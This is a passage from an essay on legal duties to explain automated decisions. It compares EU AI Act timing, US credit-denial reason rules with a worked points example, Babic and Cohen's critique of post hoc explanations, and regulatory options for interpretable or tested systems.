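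The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect in July and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as credit, employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The position of Article 86 is less clear. It is in a different chapter and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it covers only systems classified as high-risk, so people may find it hard to use before the classification rules apply.

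### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary on the regulation adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The lender must give its actual reasons, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with creditworthiness. But it doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant.

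The commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons in a points system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Nadia is an invented applicant to a lender with a pass mark of 73:

| Factor | Nadia's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
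|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 28 | 30 | 31 |
| Time in current job | 8 | 20 | 13 |
| Card debt | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 56 | 75 | 74 |

By the first method, Nadia's main problem is her time in her current job, where she is 12 points behind. By the second, it is her card debt, where she is 10 points behind. Both answers describe the real calculation correctly, and the lender may use either.

A neural network has no such column of points to compare. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, said in a 2022 circular that lenders can't use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. In a second circular, in 2023, the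 CFPB told lenders not to pick the closest reason on its sample form if the real one was something else, such as where the applicant shops.

The CFPB has since changed direction, and in May 2025 it announced the withdrawal of 67 guidance documents. Circulars only interpret the law, while the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so lenders remain bound by it in 2026 whatever the agency does with its guidance. Enforcement may weaken, though, and an applicant who receives a plausible but false reason has little chance of finding out alone that it is false.

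### Babic and Cohen's case against requiring explanations

Babic and Cohen argue that laws should not require explainable AI, because the usual post hoc methods can't deliver what lawmakers want. They call these methods "insincere-by-design" and find three faults in them.

First, the explanations are not unique, so they are a poor guide to action. If Lena should stay at her address according to one method and move to a better district according to another, she can't do both. Second, the explanations may not give the actual reasons for the decision, although lawmakers often ask for those. A Canadian bill, for example, called for "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". Third, the explanations are produced after the decision, so they can't support blame or praise, which usually depend on what actually motivated it.

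Babic and Cohen prefer interpretable models, meaning simple and usually additive ones such as linear regressions and shallow decision trees. They accept that the most accurate algorithms can't take this form in some cases, including in medicine. They think it is better to choose openly between accuracy and interpretability than to pretend that a post hoc explanation removes the need to choose.

Their objections count more against certain methods of explanation than against a duty to explain. A law can require the true reason for a decision, as the Court of Justice did with the words "actually applied" and as American law does for credit. A lender that relies on an unfaithful explanation then breaks the law, and one that can't find a faithful explanation has to change its model. This encourages lenders to use simpler models without lawmakers having to define which models are simple enough.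 It also still allows complex systems that have exact explanations, such as the forests that Izza and Marques-Silva analysed with a solver.

Simple systems, like black boxes, can lack a unique explanation. Nadia's points system is as simple as Babic and Cohen could want, yet it gives her two different main reasons. In Lena's case, either one more point for her district or a longer stay at her address would have been enough. Both statements are true of the real system, and she can use whichever suits her. People can blame the company that chose the model, provided they know what the model actually did.

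This answer depends on someone checking the explanations, so Babic and Cohen's worry about insincerity remains serious. The explanation CK received seems to have been false. More than five years passed between the first judgment in her favour and the ruling in Luxembourg, and few people would persist that long over a contract worth €10 a month. A duty to explain needs an authority that can inspect the system without waiting for a complaint.

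### What a law could require of the system

One proposal is to require fathomable models for some decisions. Rudin's version would apply only where such a model, or another interpretable one, performs as well as the black box. The requirement suits decisions in which officials apply rules that citizens are entitled to know, such as assigning teachers. It also suits predictions like re-arrest, where complex models have shown little advantage. But lawmakers would struggle to define "fathomable". A limit of ten input variables would allow a model whose variables nobody can identify, and would exclude a long rule list that gives each person a short and exact reason. A fathomable model can also be unfair, and in medicine a small loss of accuracy may cause deaths.

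A requirement that the parts be intelligible would allow more accurate models and still let an inspector find a fault like the one in the asthma graph. It fits credit and benefits well, because people often dispute how a particular fact affects the score. The drafting would need care here too, because a random forest has readable parts but makes its decisions by combining them. The law could instead require that the user of a system be able to determine the full effect of any input on a decision. An additive model would pass easily, and a forest might pass with a solver's help.

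The third approach allows any system and relies on testing and the right to contest decisions. It is the only approach available for large language models, since nobody can yet completely explain even one of their answers. Testing can measure error rates and differences between groups, which an explanation of a single case cannot. But a good average does not help an applicant whom the system has misjudged. She has to contest the decision, and for that she needs a true reason. Zerilli holds that a short account of reasons is normally enough, but here it is enough only if someone can verify it.

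These requirements can work together because they apply to different things. For decisions that seriously affect people, there is a strong case for always requiring a faithful reason and independent testing. Public authorities should also have to use an intelligible model unless they can show that it would do substantially worse, since citizens can't choose a different authority. Where no faithful reason is available, the French rule is a sensible minimum because it lets the authority consult the system but not leave the decision to it. The rule protects people only if the official actually decides, which an authority could show by publishing how often its staff depart from the system's recommendation and what happened in those cases.
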